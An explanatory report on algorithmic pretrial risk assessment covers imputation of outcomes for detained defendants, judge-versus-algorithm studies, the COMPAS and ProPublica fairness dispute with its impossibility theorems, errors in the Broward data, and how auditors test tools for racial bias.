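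Developers estimate a tool's weights, and validators compute its AUC, using only people who were released. If judges have jailed many of the obviously risky defendants, the released defendants are more alike and harder to rank, so the AUC could be higher among everyone arrested. It could also be lower if the detained people differ in ways the tool does not measure.

### Filling in the gaps

Developers who want to use the whole caseload must assign assumed outcomes to detained defendants, a step called imputation. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much the choice of imputation method matters. They used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020, in which about 3.8% of defendants failed to appear. Among those denied bail, 0.01% failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. The researchers treated a case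 as having no reliable outcome if the judge denied bail, the defendant had not paid bail in full, or some other event had probably kept the defendant in jail.

They compared five ways to handle those cases:

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | Detained people would have come to court anyway |
| Count detention as a missed date | The judge was right to expect every detained person to miss court |
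| Drop detained people | The missing cases are like a random sample of all cases |
| Drop them, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced release, and everyone had some chance of it |
| Copy outcomes from the most similar released people | Similar records mean similar behavior |

In the example of 100 people, the failure rate is 14% using the recorded outcomes as they are, 44% counting detention as failure, and 20% leaving out the detained. The court's data doesn't show which rate is right.

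Steging and Zbiegień used each of the five imputation methods to train three kinds of model: logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. They compared the models' predictions for about 18,000 held-out cases. Changing the imputation method altered the predictions more than changing the kind of model did. It also changed which facts the XGBoost model relied on. The leading offense and the type of attorney were always among the top three, but only nine facts were in the top 15 under all five methods, while another twelve were there under some methods but not others.

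Giving extra weight to released people who resembled the detained gave almost the same results as dropping the detained. That may mean the correction was unnecessary, or that the recorded facts could not capture why judges detained people. The test cannot show which, because it also lacks true outcomes for the detained.

All the models predicted poorly, even for defendants whose outcomes were known. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored about 10 to 11. The researchers trained them on samples in which half the defendants had missed court, so the raw predictions should not be read as probabilities for a population in which 3.8% missed court. The experiment is good evidence that imputation matters, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a tool that a court uses.

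A defendant can show that an old conviction belongs to someone else, but the choice of assumption is hard to challenge because nobody can prove that a detained stranger in the training data would have come to court. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that developers can run a model under the two most extreme assumptions to see how much its predictions change.

### Learning from lenient judges

The random assignment of judges, which helped researchers measure the effects of detention, also provides evidence about some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the judge who released 70 of 100 similar defendants is strict, and a more lenient judge in the same courthouse releases 90 of another 100. If cases are assigned randomly, the two groups should be alike. The strict judge's group had 14 missed dates and the lenient judge's has 21. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge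 released, the extra 20 people account for the extra 7 missed dates, a rate of 35%. Assuming that detained people behave like released ones would have given an estimate of 20%.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this idea to compare judges with an algorithm. They studied about 758,000 release decisions in New York City, from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. New York suited the comparison because its law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Elsewhere, a judge may have another lawful reason to release a risky defendant. The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear. It combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

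A fair test has to use people whose outcomes are known. One way is to start with the 90 people the lenient judge released and have the algorithm jail the 20 with the highest predicted risk. That leaves 70 people released, the same number as under the strict judge. If 9 of the 20 had missed court, 12 missed dates would remain, compared with 14 for the strict judge. The algorithm would have done better with the same number of people in jail.

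This comparison can only add detentions to a lenient judge's decisions. An algorithm that ran the whole system might release some of the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed, but the comparison has no outcomes for them. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated results for these defendants under a range of assumptions about how much riskier they were than their records suggested.

In the simulations, the algorithm could either cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, so the first figure does not predict how much offenses such as robbery would fall. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities in jailing while achieving these gains.

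The judges' errors help explain the size of the gains. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results, stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of predicted risk instead of choosing the next riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it applied their usual reasoning consistently.

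The figures are upper limits from a simulation in which every judge follows the algorithm. The model was also built for New York and uses far more information than the nine facts in the PSA. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than judges did on their own, so one algorithm's advantage over judges does not necessarily carry over to another.

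### Judging the judges with fewer assumptions

Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume a lot about what judges want. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have misjudged the risk, or may think jail is especially harmful to teenagers. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether any combination of such preferences and private information could justify a judge's decisions.

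The test relies on the fact that if a judge releases everyone below some level of risk and detains everyone above it, the released people must have a lower average risk than the detained people. This holds wherever the judge draws the line and whatever the judge learned in the courtroom. Suppose a judge releases some of the riskiest tenth of defendants, and 45% of those released miss court. The same judge detains some of the safest tenth, and at most 30% of those detained could have missed court if released. No single threshold would produce both choices, so at least some of the judge's predictions were wrong.

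The "at most" figure comes from lenient judges. In the earlier example, the lenient judge's group had 21 missed dates and 10 people in jail, so between 21 and 31 of every 100 such defendants would miss court if all were released. Of the 70 people the strict judge released, 14 missed court, which leaves between 7 and 17 of the 30 detained people who would have missed court, or 23% to 57%. Researchers call such a range a bound. It is less precise than an imputed number, but it relies only on the random assignment of cases, not on a guess about the people every judge detains.

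Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York City judges with the most cases, using the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues. These judges had decided 243,118 cases involving Black or white defendants, at least 5,000 per judge. The researchers predicted each defendant's risk with a model trained on other judges' cases and sorted the defendants into ten risk groups. They ran the test several times, each time allowing judges to treat defendants differently based on a different set of factors, such as race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony.

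When preferences could vary with race and age, 48% of the 25 judges failed the test. Some would fail by chance, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 20%, or five judges. It was 32% when preferences could vary with race and felony charges instead. When the researchers counted a new arrest as well as a missed court date as a pretrial failure, at least 64% of judges made decisions that no accurate prediction could justify.

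Judges erred by reacting too little to differences in risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. The clearest errors all came from the two safest and two riskiest tenths of defendants, mostly in cases with Black defendants. For defendants in the middle, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate prediction.

Rambachan found that replacing judges with an algorithm only in the kinds of cases where they made systematic mistakes gave results at least as good as the judges' own. Rambachan and Ludwig found that replacing judges in every case brought no gain or made things worse for a middle range of views about how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date. This was true even for judges who had failed the test for systematic mistakes.

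A judge can still fail the test for reasons other than poor prediction. The test assumes that, apart from the listed characteristics, such as age, a fact matters to the judge only because it helps predict risk. But being the only caregiver for a sick parent, for example, could make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to order jail. A judge who released such people despite knowing the risk would appear in the data to have misjudged it. The cases also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

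### Lay people against COMPAS

In a laboratory, researchers can avoid missing outcomes by choosing only defendants whose later record is known. In the best-known experiment of this kind, described by Lin and colleagues (2020) in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward County data. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

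The design helped the participants, however, because they learned whether each answer was right immediately after giving it. Over 50 cases, people can learn from that feedback roughly how many defendants reoffend and which facts in the descriptions are worth attention. Someone who begins by expecting nearly everyone to reoffend can correct the mistake within a few minutes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants were considerably less accurate in later experiments without immediate feedback, including Lin and colleagues' own.

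Judges' working conditions are closer to those in the later experiments. A released defendant may not miss court or be arrested again for months, and the judge who made the release decision may never hear about it. A judge who jails someone unnecessarily gets no feedback on the mistake, because the detained person has no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

The laboratory task is still easier than a real bail hearing in one respect. Participants received a few relevant facts in the same format every time, while judges have to pick them out of police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's behavior. Some of that material may improve a judge's prediction and some may distort it. The experiments cannot measure either effect because they compare COMPAS with people reading a summary, not with a judge in court.

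## The COMPAS dispute and why fairness measures conflict

Much of the research on COMPAS relies on records that journalists collected in Broward County, Florida. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a given score meant about the same thing regardless of a defendant's race. Both sides' calculations were correct. Researchers then proved that no tool can satisfy both ideas of fairness at once, except in two special cases.

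### What ProPublica counted

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. It searched for each person's later criminal record, up to April 1, 2016, by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

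The reporters counted a person as a reoffender if they were arrested again within two years of the score, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They did not analyze COMPAS's separate failure-to-appear score, so the dispute covers only one of the two risks a bail judge usually has to predict.

COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the company's guide, both interest supervision agencies more than low scores do. After the reporters removed people with too short a record, 7,214 defendants remained. The table gives ProPublica's results for the two largest racial groups.

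| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had labeled higher risk. This mistake is the more damaging one for a defendant, and its rate was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants, almost twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labeled low risk. This more lenient mistake was more common for white defendants.

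The article opened with two arrests for petty theft. COMPAS gave a score of 8 to an 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and had a few juvenile misdemeanors on her record. It gave a 3 to a 41-year-old white man who had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The reporters chose these cases because the scores were so wrong, so the evidence for bias has to come from the table.

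### The replies

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. The company calculated how often COMPAS's labels were wrong among the defendants who received them. Of those labeled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so by this measure the tool slightly disadvantaged white defendants.

Both calculations start with the same 805 Black defendants, who were labeled higher risk but had no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by the number of Black defendants with no new arrest, which gives 45%. Northpointe divided it by the number of Black defendants labeled higher risk, which gives 37%. The 45% figure matters to a defendant who will not be arrested again, because it is the chance of being labeled higher risk anyway, while the 37% figure matters to a judge deciding whether to trust the label.

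Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Lowenkamp had helped develop the PSA. Using 5,278 defendants from ProPublica's data, they applied the standard test for bias in educational and psychological testing, which is whether a score predicts the same result for members of different groups.

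| COMPAS category | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. The researchers concluded that Black defendants had higher average scores because they had more new arrests, and that a difference in averages is not bias.

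Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, when the company had designed them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was giving those scales to people awaiting trial, so this is mainly a criticism of the county. They also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as high risk. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to almost three. ProPublica had found similar rates at that cutoff, 16% and 5%.

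They were right about one statistical point. ProPublica had reported that a high score distinguished risky from safe defendants less well among Black people. The result behind that claim narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000. The gap in error rates does not depend on that result.

The two sides also reported different accuracy figures. Flores and colleagues found an AUC of 0.71, with almost no difference by race, while ProPublica's analysis found 0.66 on a similar measure. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* attributes the lower figure to a method that let it include people with less than two years of records.

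### Why equal labels produce unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two sets of figures fit together. Northpointe had defended COMPAS on the ground of **predictive parity**, which means that the same share of people labeled high risk go on to a new arrest in each group. ProPublica had in effect asked for **error rate balance**, which means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. One equation connects them:

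FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- *p* is the group's base rate of new arrests.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who have a new arrest.
- *FNR* is the false negative rate.
- *FPR* is the false positive rate.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have a new arrest, and the tool correctly labels (1−FNR) × *pN* of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 60% means 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct high-risk labels by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1−*p*)*N*, the number of people with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

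Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in each of two groups of 600 people. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 50% and 40%.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 300 | 240 |
| Of these, labeled high risk (65%) | 195 | 156 |
| Everyone labeled high risk | 325 | 260 |
| False positives | 130 | 104 |
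| People with no new arrest | 300 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests in both. But people who will not be arrested again are 50% more likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group. More people in that group are arrested again, so the tool applies more high-risk labels and makes more mistakes, and there are fewer people without a new arrest to share those mistakes.

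The same thing happens at any cutoff where a tool has predictive parity and base rates differ. Some critics thought ProPublica should have set the cutoff above 7 instead of above 4. Chouldechova found a large gap there too, and noted that such a high cutoff misses many reoffenders. It would suit few agencies because, in published estimates, a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

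A designer can choose which quantity to leave unequal. To give Black defendants in Broward the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping the high-risk label equally reliable for both groups, the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black defendants who are later arrested again, up from 28%. Alternatively, the designer can set a separate cutoff for each group and let the label's reliability differ, which Chouldechova considers preferable in at least some cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with an invented score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. No shared cutoff closed the gap in error rates, but lowering the second group's cutoff to a 30% risk did, raising its false positive rate to the first group's 26.9%. As a result, some people in the second group are labeled high-risk at a level of risk that would be labeled low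 in the first group.

### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's equation concerns labels, which have only two values. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Each score matches the observed rate of new arrests in both groups separately.
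- **Balance for the negative class.** People who will have no new arrest get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

Calibration conflicts with the two balance conditions when base rates differ, as a short calculation shows. Let *a* be the average score of people who will have a new arrest, and *b* the average score of people who will not. The balance conditions require *a* and *b* to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal its base rate, *p*, which means *pa* + (1−*p*)*b* = *p*, so *b* = *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−*a*). If *a* is 0.6, then *b* is 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.27 in a group with a base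 rate of 40%. When base rates differ, *b* can be the same in both groups only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

The two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, do not help a court much. No tool comes close to perfect prediction. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee a useful score, because a tool could then meet them by giving everyone the same number.

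A score can almost meet all three conditions only if it is almost perfect or the groups have almost equal base rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the total violation of the three conditions equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are represented among people with and without the outcome. Halving that error would halve the total violation, so making a tool more accurate also reduces the conflict.

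The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's private estimate. A county that drops its tool because of unequal error rates goes back to relying on judges, who face the same constraint and whose error rates are harder to measure.

Some researchers have looked for ways around the result. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who found conditions under which calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. Chouldechova's equation implies that high-risk decisions must then be right more often in one group than in the other. The 2026 paper instead proposes a rule that leads people to change their behavior, which changes the base rates. Both kinds of fairness can then hold, but only if the rule makes the groups' base rates equal, because the equation still applies. That is more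 plausible for a tax audit, where people may know the rule and plan around it, than for a bail formula that few people have heard of before their arrest.

### Arguments for each measure

The case for equal error rates rests on how risk labels affect people who would not reoffend. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives one penalty to everyone labeled low risk and a heavier one to everyone labeled high risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the racial gap in the average penalty equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants in Broward who did not reoffend would spend about six more days in jail, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. Longer records do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk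 label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

This argument depends on what a high score leads to. If it brought only a text reminder or help with transport, the group with more false positives would get more help.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) raise a deeper objection, called the problem of infra-marginality. A group's error rate depends on the risk of everyone in it, including people far from the cutoff, so error rates can differ between groups even when a court treats equally risky people identically. Suppose every defendant has a true risk of either 60% or 20%, the tool estimates it exactly, and a court labels anyone above 35% high risk. Group A has 50 people at each level. Group B has 25 at 60% and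 75 at 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Expected new arrests | 40 | 30 |
| False positives | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negatives | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The pattern resembles the one in Broward County, even though this tool makes no avoidable mistakes and ignores group membership. The court would have to label about 17 low-risk people in Group B as high risk to raise that group's false positive rate to 33%, or label some of the riskiest people in Group A as low risk to lower Group A's rate. Either change would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

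The example is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof that a tool favors one race. But people who do not reoffend are still labeled high-risk more than twice as often in Group A, and a county may reasonably want to reduce that burden by making the label's consequences less harsh.

Calibration lets a judge read a risk score the same way for defendants of any race. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and a 45% risk for Black defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same score differently by race, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. Without knowing it, a judge would jail Black defendants at a lower level of risk. A tool that lacks calibration is therefore hard to defend.

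But an unfair tool can easily be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighborhood. A bank that scores applicants only by neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history, can produce calibrated scores and still turn away reliable borrowers who live in low-scoring neighborhoods. In the example above, a tool that used only a defendant's group would score everyone in Group A at 40% and everyone in Group B at 30%. Both scores would be calibrated, but with the cutoff at 35%, the court would label everyone in Group A high risk, including 50 people whose true risk is 20%, and nobody in Group B.

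Predictive parity also depends on how scores are spread among the people above the cutoff, so even a calibrated score can fail it when one group has more people far above the cutoff.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone. That can mean using a trait, such as sex, that other definitions of fairness exclude. In Broward, 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating, according to ProPublica. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

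Their approach works only if the estimates measure the right thing, and they acknowledge that arrest records may not. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit a new offense, and police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records would show base rates of 40% and 30%, and a score calibrated to arrests would rate the first group as riskier. Checking the score against the same records would not reveal the mistake. The measured error rates would also be wrong, because some people counted as false positives did reoffend. Such errors could be large, since police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the 2015 national figures that Chouldechova cites.

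The same arrest record may mean different things for Black and white defendants. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests suggested little about a Black man except that he lived in the city, but suggested real trouble about a white man. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US data also tend to be younger than white defendants, so a tool that adds points for youth will add them to Black defendants' scores more often.

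These arguments support requiring calibration, then checking error rates to see who bears the mistakes, and doubting both measures where arrests are a poor guide to offenses. They do not produce a formula, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves the stronger result that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair.

### Faults in the Broward data

Three years after the investigation, the economist Barenstein plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS score and found a mistake in the data that both sides had used (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). The records ended on April 1, 2016, so anyone scored after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. The file therefore included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded.

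| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Higher-risk labels that were right | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and none of the 998 was in that group. The false negative rates barely changed, because COMPAS had given the extra people much the same scores as other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The mathematical explanation for it also holds, because the base rates still differ by about 13 percentage points.

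Northpointe's case still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. The gap between Black and white defendants in how often the higher-risk label was right grows from about four points to six, and about half the white defendants given that label had no new arrest. Any claim about the absolute level of risk needs correcting, because the overall rate of new arrests falls from 45.1% to 36.2% and the share of higher-risk labels that were right falls from 61% to 52%. Northpointe and Flores et al. both used the faulty file without noticing the error, so their published arrest rates are also too high.

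Deleting rows cannot fix other faults in the data. Bao and colleagues point out that a two-year follow-up includes arrests made after the original case closed, when the person was no longer awaiting trial. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the file does not clearly show who was detained and who was released before trial, which makes it hard to study what would have happened under a different decision. The Broward figures therefore indicate how COMPAS scores related to later arrests in one county, but they are poor evidence about the risk of releasing someone before trial.

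The file has nevertheless become, in Barenstein's judgment, perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers often test a new method on the Broward defendants and report that it makes predictions fairer. Bao and colleagues argue against this practice because the recorded outcomes are not reliable ground truth and fairer predictions may not lead judges to fairer decisions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still uses the data as its case study. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave records of 1,000 of the defendants to language models. Mallari and colleagues acknowledged the objections and said they were using the records to study how the models decide, rather than as a benchmark.

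## How a pretrial tool is audited for racial bias, and what can be done about it

Before calculating anything, an auditor has to choose an outcome to study, the groups to compare and a standard for judging the tool, and each choice can change the result.

An audit should test a score against the outcome it is meant to predict. A tool with separate scores for missed court dates and new arrests needs a separate test for each.

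Courts record race inconsistently, which makes it hard to choose the groups to compare. For this reason, *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) compared only Black and non-Black defendants in San Francisco. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which studied New York, counted Hispanic defendants as Black or white according to their recorded race. Neither comparison could show whether a tool was unfair to Hispanic defendants in particular.

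No imperfect tool can pass every fairness test when base rates differ between racial groups, so an audit that demands perfection will fail all of them. Comparing two tools helps a county decide which one to use. Comparing a tool with the judges it advises is more useful, because it can indicate whether the tool would widen or narrow the existing racial gap. That comparison is also the hardest to make, because the judges' decisions determine which defendants' outcomes appear in the data.

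### Testing the scores, the inputs and the advice

Auditors usually start by testing calibration by race, which means comparing how often Black and white defendants with the same score failed. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that in Broward County, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a COMPAS score of 7 were rearrested. Small counties may not have enough cases for this test. If only 40 Black defendants have the top score and their true failure rate is 30%, chance alone could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 16% to 44%.

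Auditors next calculate the AUC within each group. A lower AUC for Black defendants means that the tool ranks them by risk less reliably. That is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the tool's design is at fault, because any tool has more difficulty ranking people whose risks are similar.

The published results are mostly reassuring on these tests. In the 11 studies Desmarais and colleagues reviewed, accuracy was generally similar across racial groups, though three studies found weaker prediction for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this conclusion is based on predictive parity, and that comparing error rates might have given a different result. PSA validations in places such as Kentucky, Los Angeles and San Francisco also cover only people whom judges released.

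The auditor then examines each input, since a fact can predict well for one group and badly for another. Unstable housing, for example, might predict risk less well for minority defendants than for white defendants, which the auditor could detect by estimating its weight separately for each group. The auditor can also check what the tool leaves out, because a tool that ignores useful facts can discriminate even though its scores are calibrated, as in redlining. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any company had done this on purpose. But a standard regression predicted violent rearrest in Broward slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, so COMPAS was not using all the available information.

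Finally, the auditor has to look at release recommendations, because a fair score can still lead to unequal treatment. Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts written descriptions of a defendant, varying the defendant's race and risk level. A high risk level made participants more likely to recommend release with conditions rather than without when the defendant was white, but risk level made no significant difference when the defendant was Black. The cases were invented, but an audit of the scores alone could not have found this pattern.

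### What arrest records hide

Suppose two 25-year-olds, Chris and Sam, use illegal drugs equally often, but police patrol Chris's neighborhood much more heavily. Chris has a misdemeanor drug conviction and a pending drug charge, while Sam has no record. If police now arrest both for shoplifting, Chris gets four points on the PSA's new-arrest scale, which convert to a score of 3. Sam gets no points and a score of 1.

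After both are released, police are also more likely to catch Chris with drugs again. If they do, an auditor who compares the scores with arrest records will conclude that the tool was right about both of them. But the heavier patrols raised Chris's score and led to the arrest that seemed to confirm it.

The size of this bias is uncertain. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data is 12.4% to 19.0% higher for Black people than for otherwise similar white people, depending on the method. Another study estimates a racial gap of about 11% in who is held before trial, and the paper treats the similarity between the two gaps as a strong indication, though not proof, that biased arrests are responsible. This is fairly weak evidence, since gaps of similar size can have different causes. The estimate also depends on which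 facts are used to judge people "otherwise similar". Flores and colleagues used a different set and found no significant effect of race.

This problem affects some outcomes less than others. Courts record missed hearings, so the number does not depend on where police patrol, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in studies that use such outcomes. Arrests for serious violence are also safer to use than arrests for minor crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offenses matched victims' reports and people's own accounts of their behavior. But violent arrests before trial are rare, so an auditor may have too few to compare groups precisely. The PSA's new-arrest score is the most vulnerable to the problem because it also counts minor offenses.

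### Booking charges in San Francisco

Police also influence a tool through the charges they choose. In San Francisco, the arresting officer selects the booking charge with almost no oversight. Prosecutors take about 48 hours to decide which charges to file, but staff complete the PSA within 24 hours so that low-risk people can leave jail quickly. The tool therefore uses the officer's booking charge.

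Lum and Price worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights cases, and Boudin worked at the city's public defender's office. They collected 1,916 assessments from the city's PSA pilot in 2016 and 2017. Under the local decision framework, charges such as robbery or felony domestic violence automatically led to a recommendation against release. Charges on a second list, including arson and misdemeanor domestic violence, raised the recommendation by one level.

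The researchers wrote software that reproduced the original recommendations in 97.4% of cases. They then ran it again, using only charges that had ended in a conviction. The table covers the 88% of cases in which the courts had resolved every charge.

| | Using booking charges | Using only conviction charges |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recommendation against release | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Recommendation raised one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
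| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

In 27.4% of cases, charges that never led to a conviction had produced a stricter recommendation.

Unproven charges triggered the automatic recommendation against release for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, and the violence flag for 14.5% and 8.2%. Yet they made the final recommendation stricter for almost equal shares, 27.2% and 27.5%, because more Black defendants already had one of the two strictest recommendations based on their risk scores, so a charge had less room to raise them. Lum and colleagues warn that if a county made its framework more lenient, the racial gap could appear in final recommendations too. Judges also see the violence flag and the automatic recommendation on the form, and may react to them whatever the final recommendation is.

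A conviction is an imperfect test of whether a charge was fair. Some people are acquitted of things they did, which would make the 27.4% figure too high. Others plead guilty to inflated charges, perhaps because the tool's recommendation helped keep them in jail, which would make the figure too low. The sample also covers only public defender clients in one city. Still, the study found a problem that an ordinary validation would miss. The PSA's two six-point scores ignore the current charge, so nearly all the harm came from the violence flag and San Francisco's own rules.

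### Comparing people who would behave the same way

Many studies of discrimination compare Black and white defendants with similar criminal records. That works badly if policing has affected the records. Arnold and colleagues instead compared Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

The table illustrates the idea with an invented judge who sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

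| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 30 | 40 |
| Number of these released | 18 (60%) | 22 (55%) |
| Would not commit misconduct | 70 | 60 |
| Number of these released | 63 (90%) | 51 (85%) |
| Total released | 81 | 73 |

The judge's release rate is 8 percentage points higher for white defendants. Among people who would behave the same way if released, the gap is 5 points. The other 3 points reflect the difference in risk between the groups.

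In real data, the researchers could count misconduct only among released people, because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. They used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how many defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released. For each race, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Misconduct tends to rise with leniency, since lenient judges release riskier people. They extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released.

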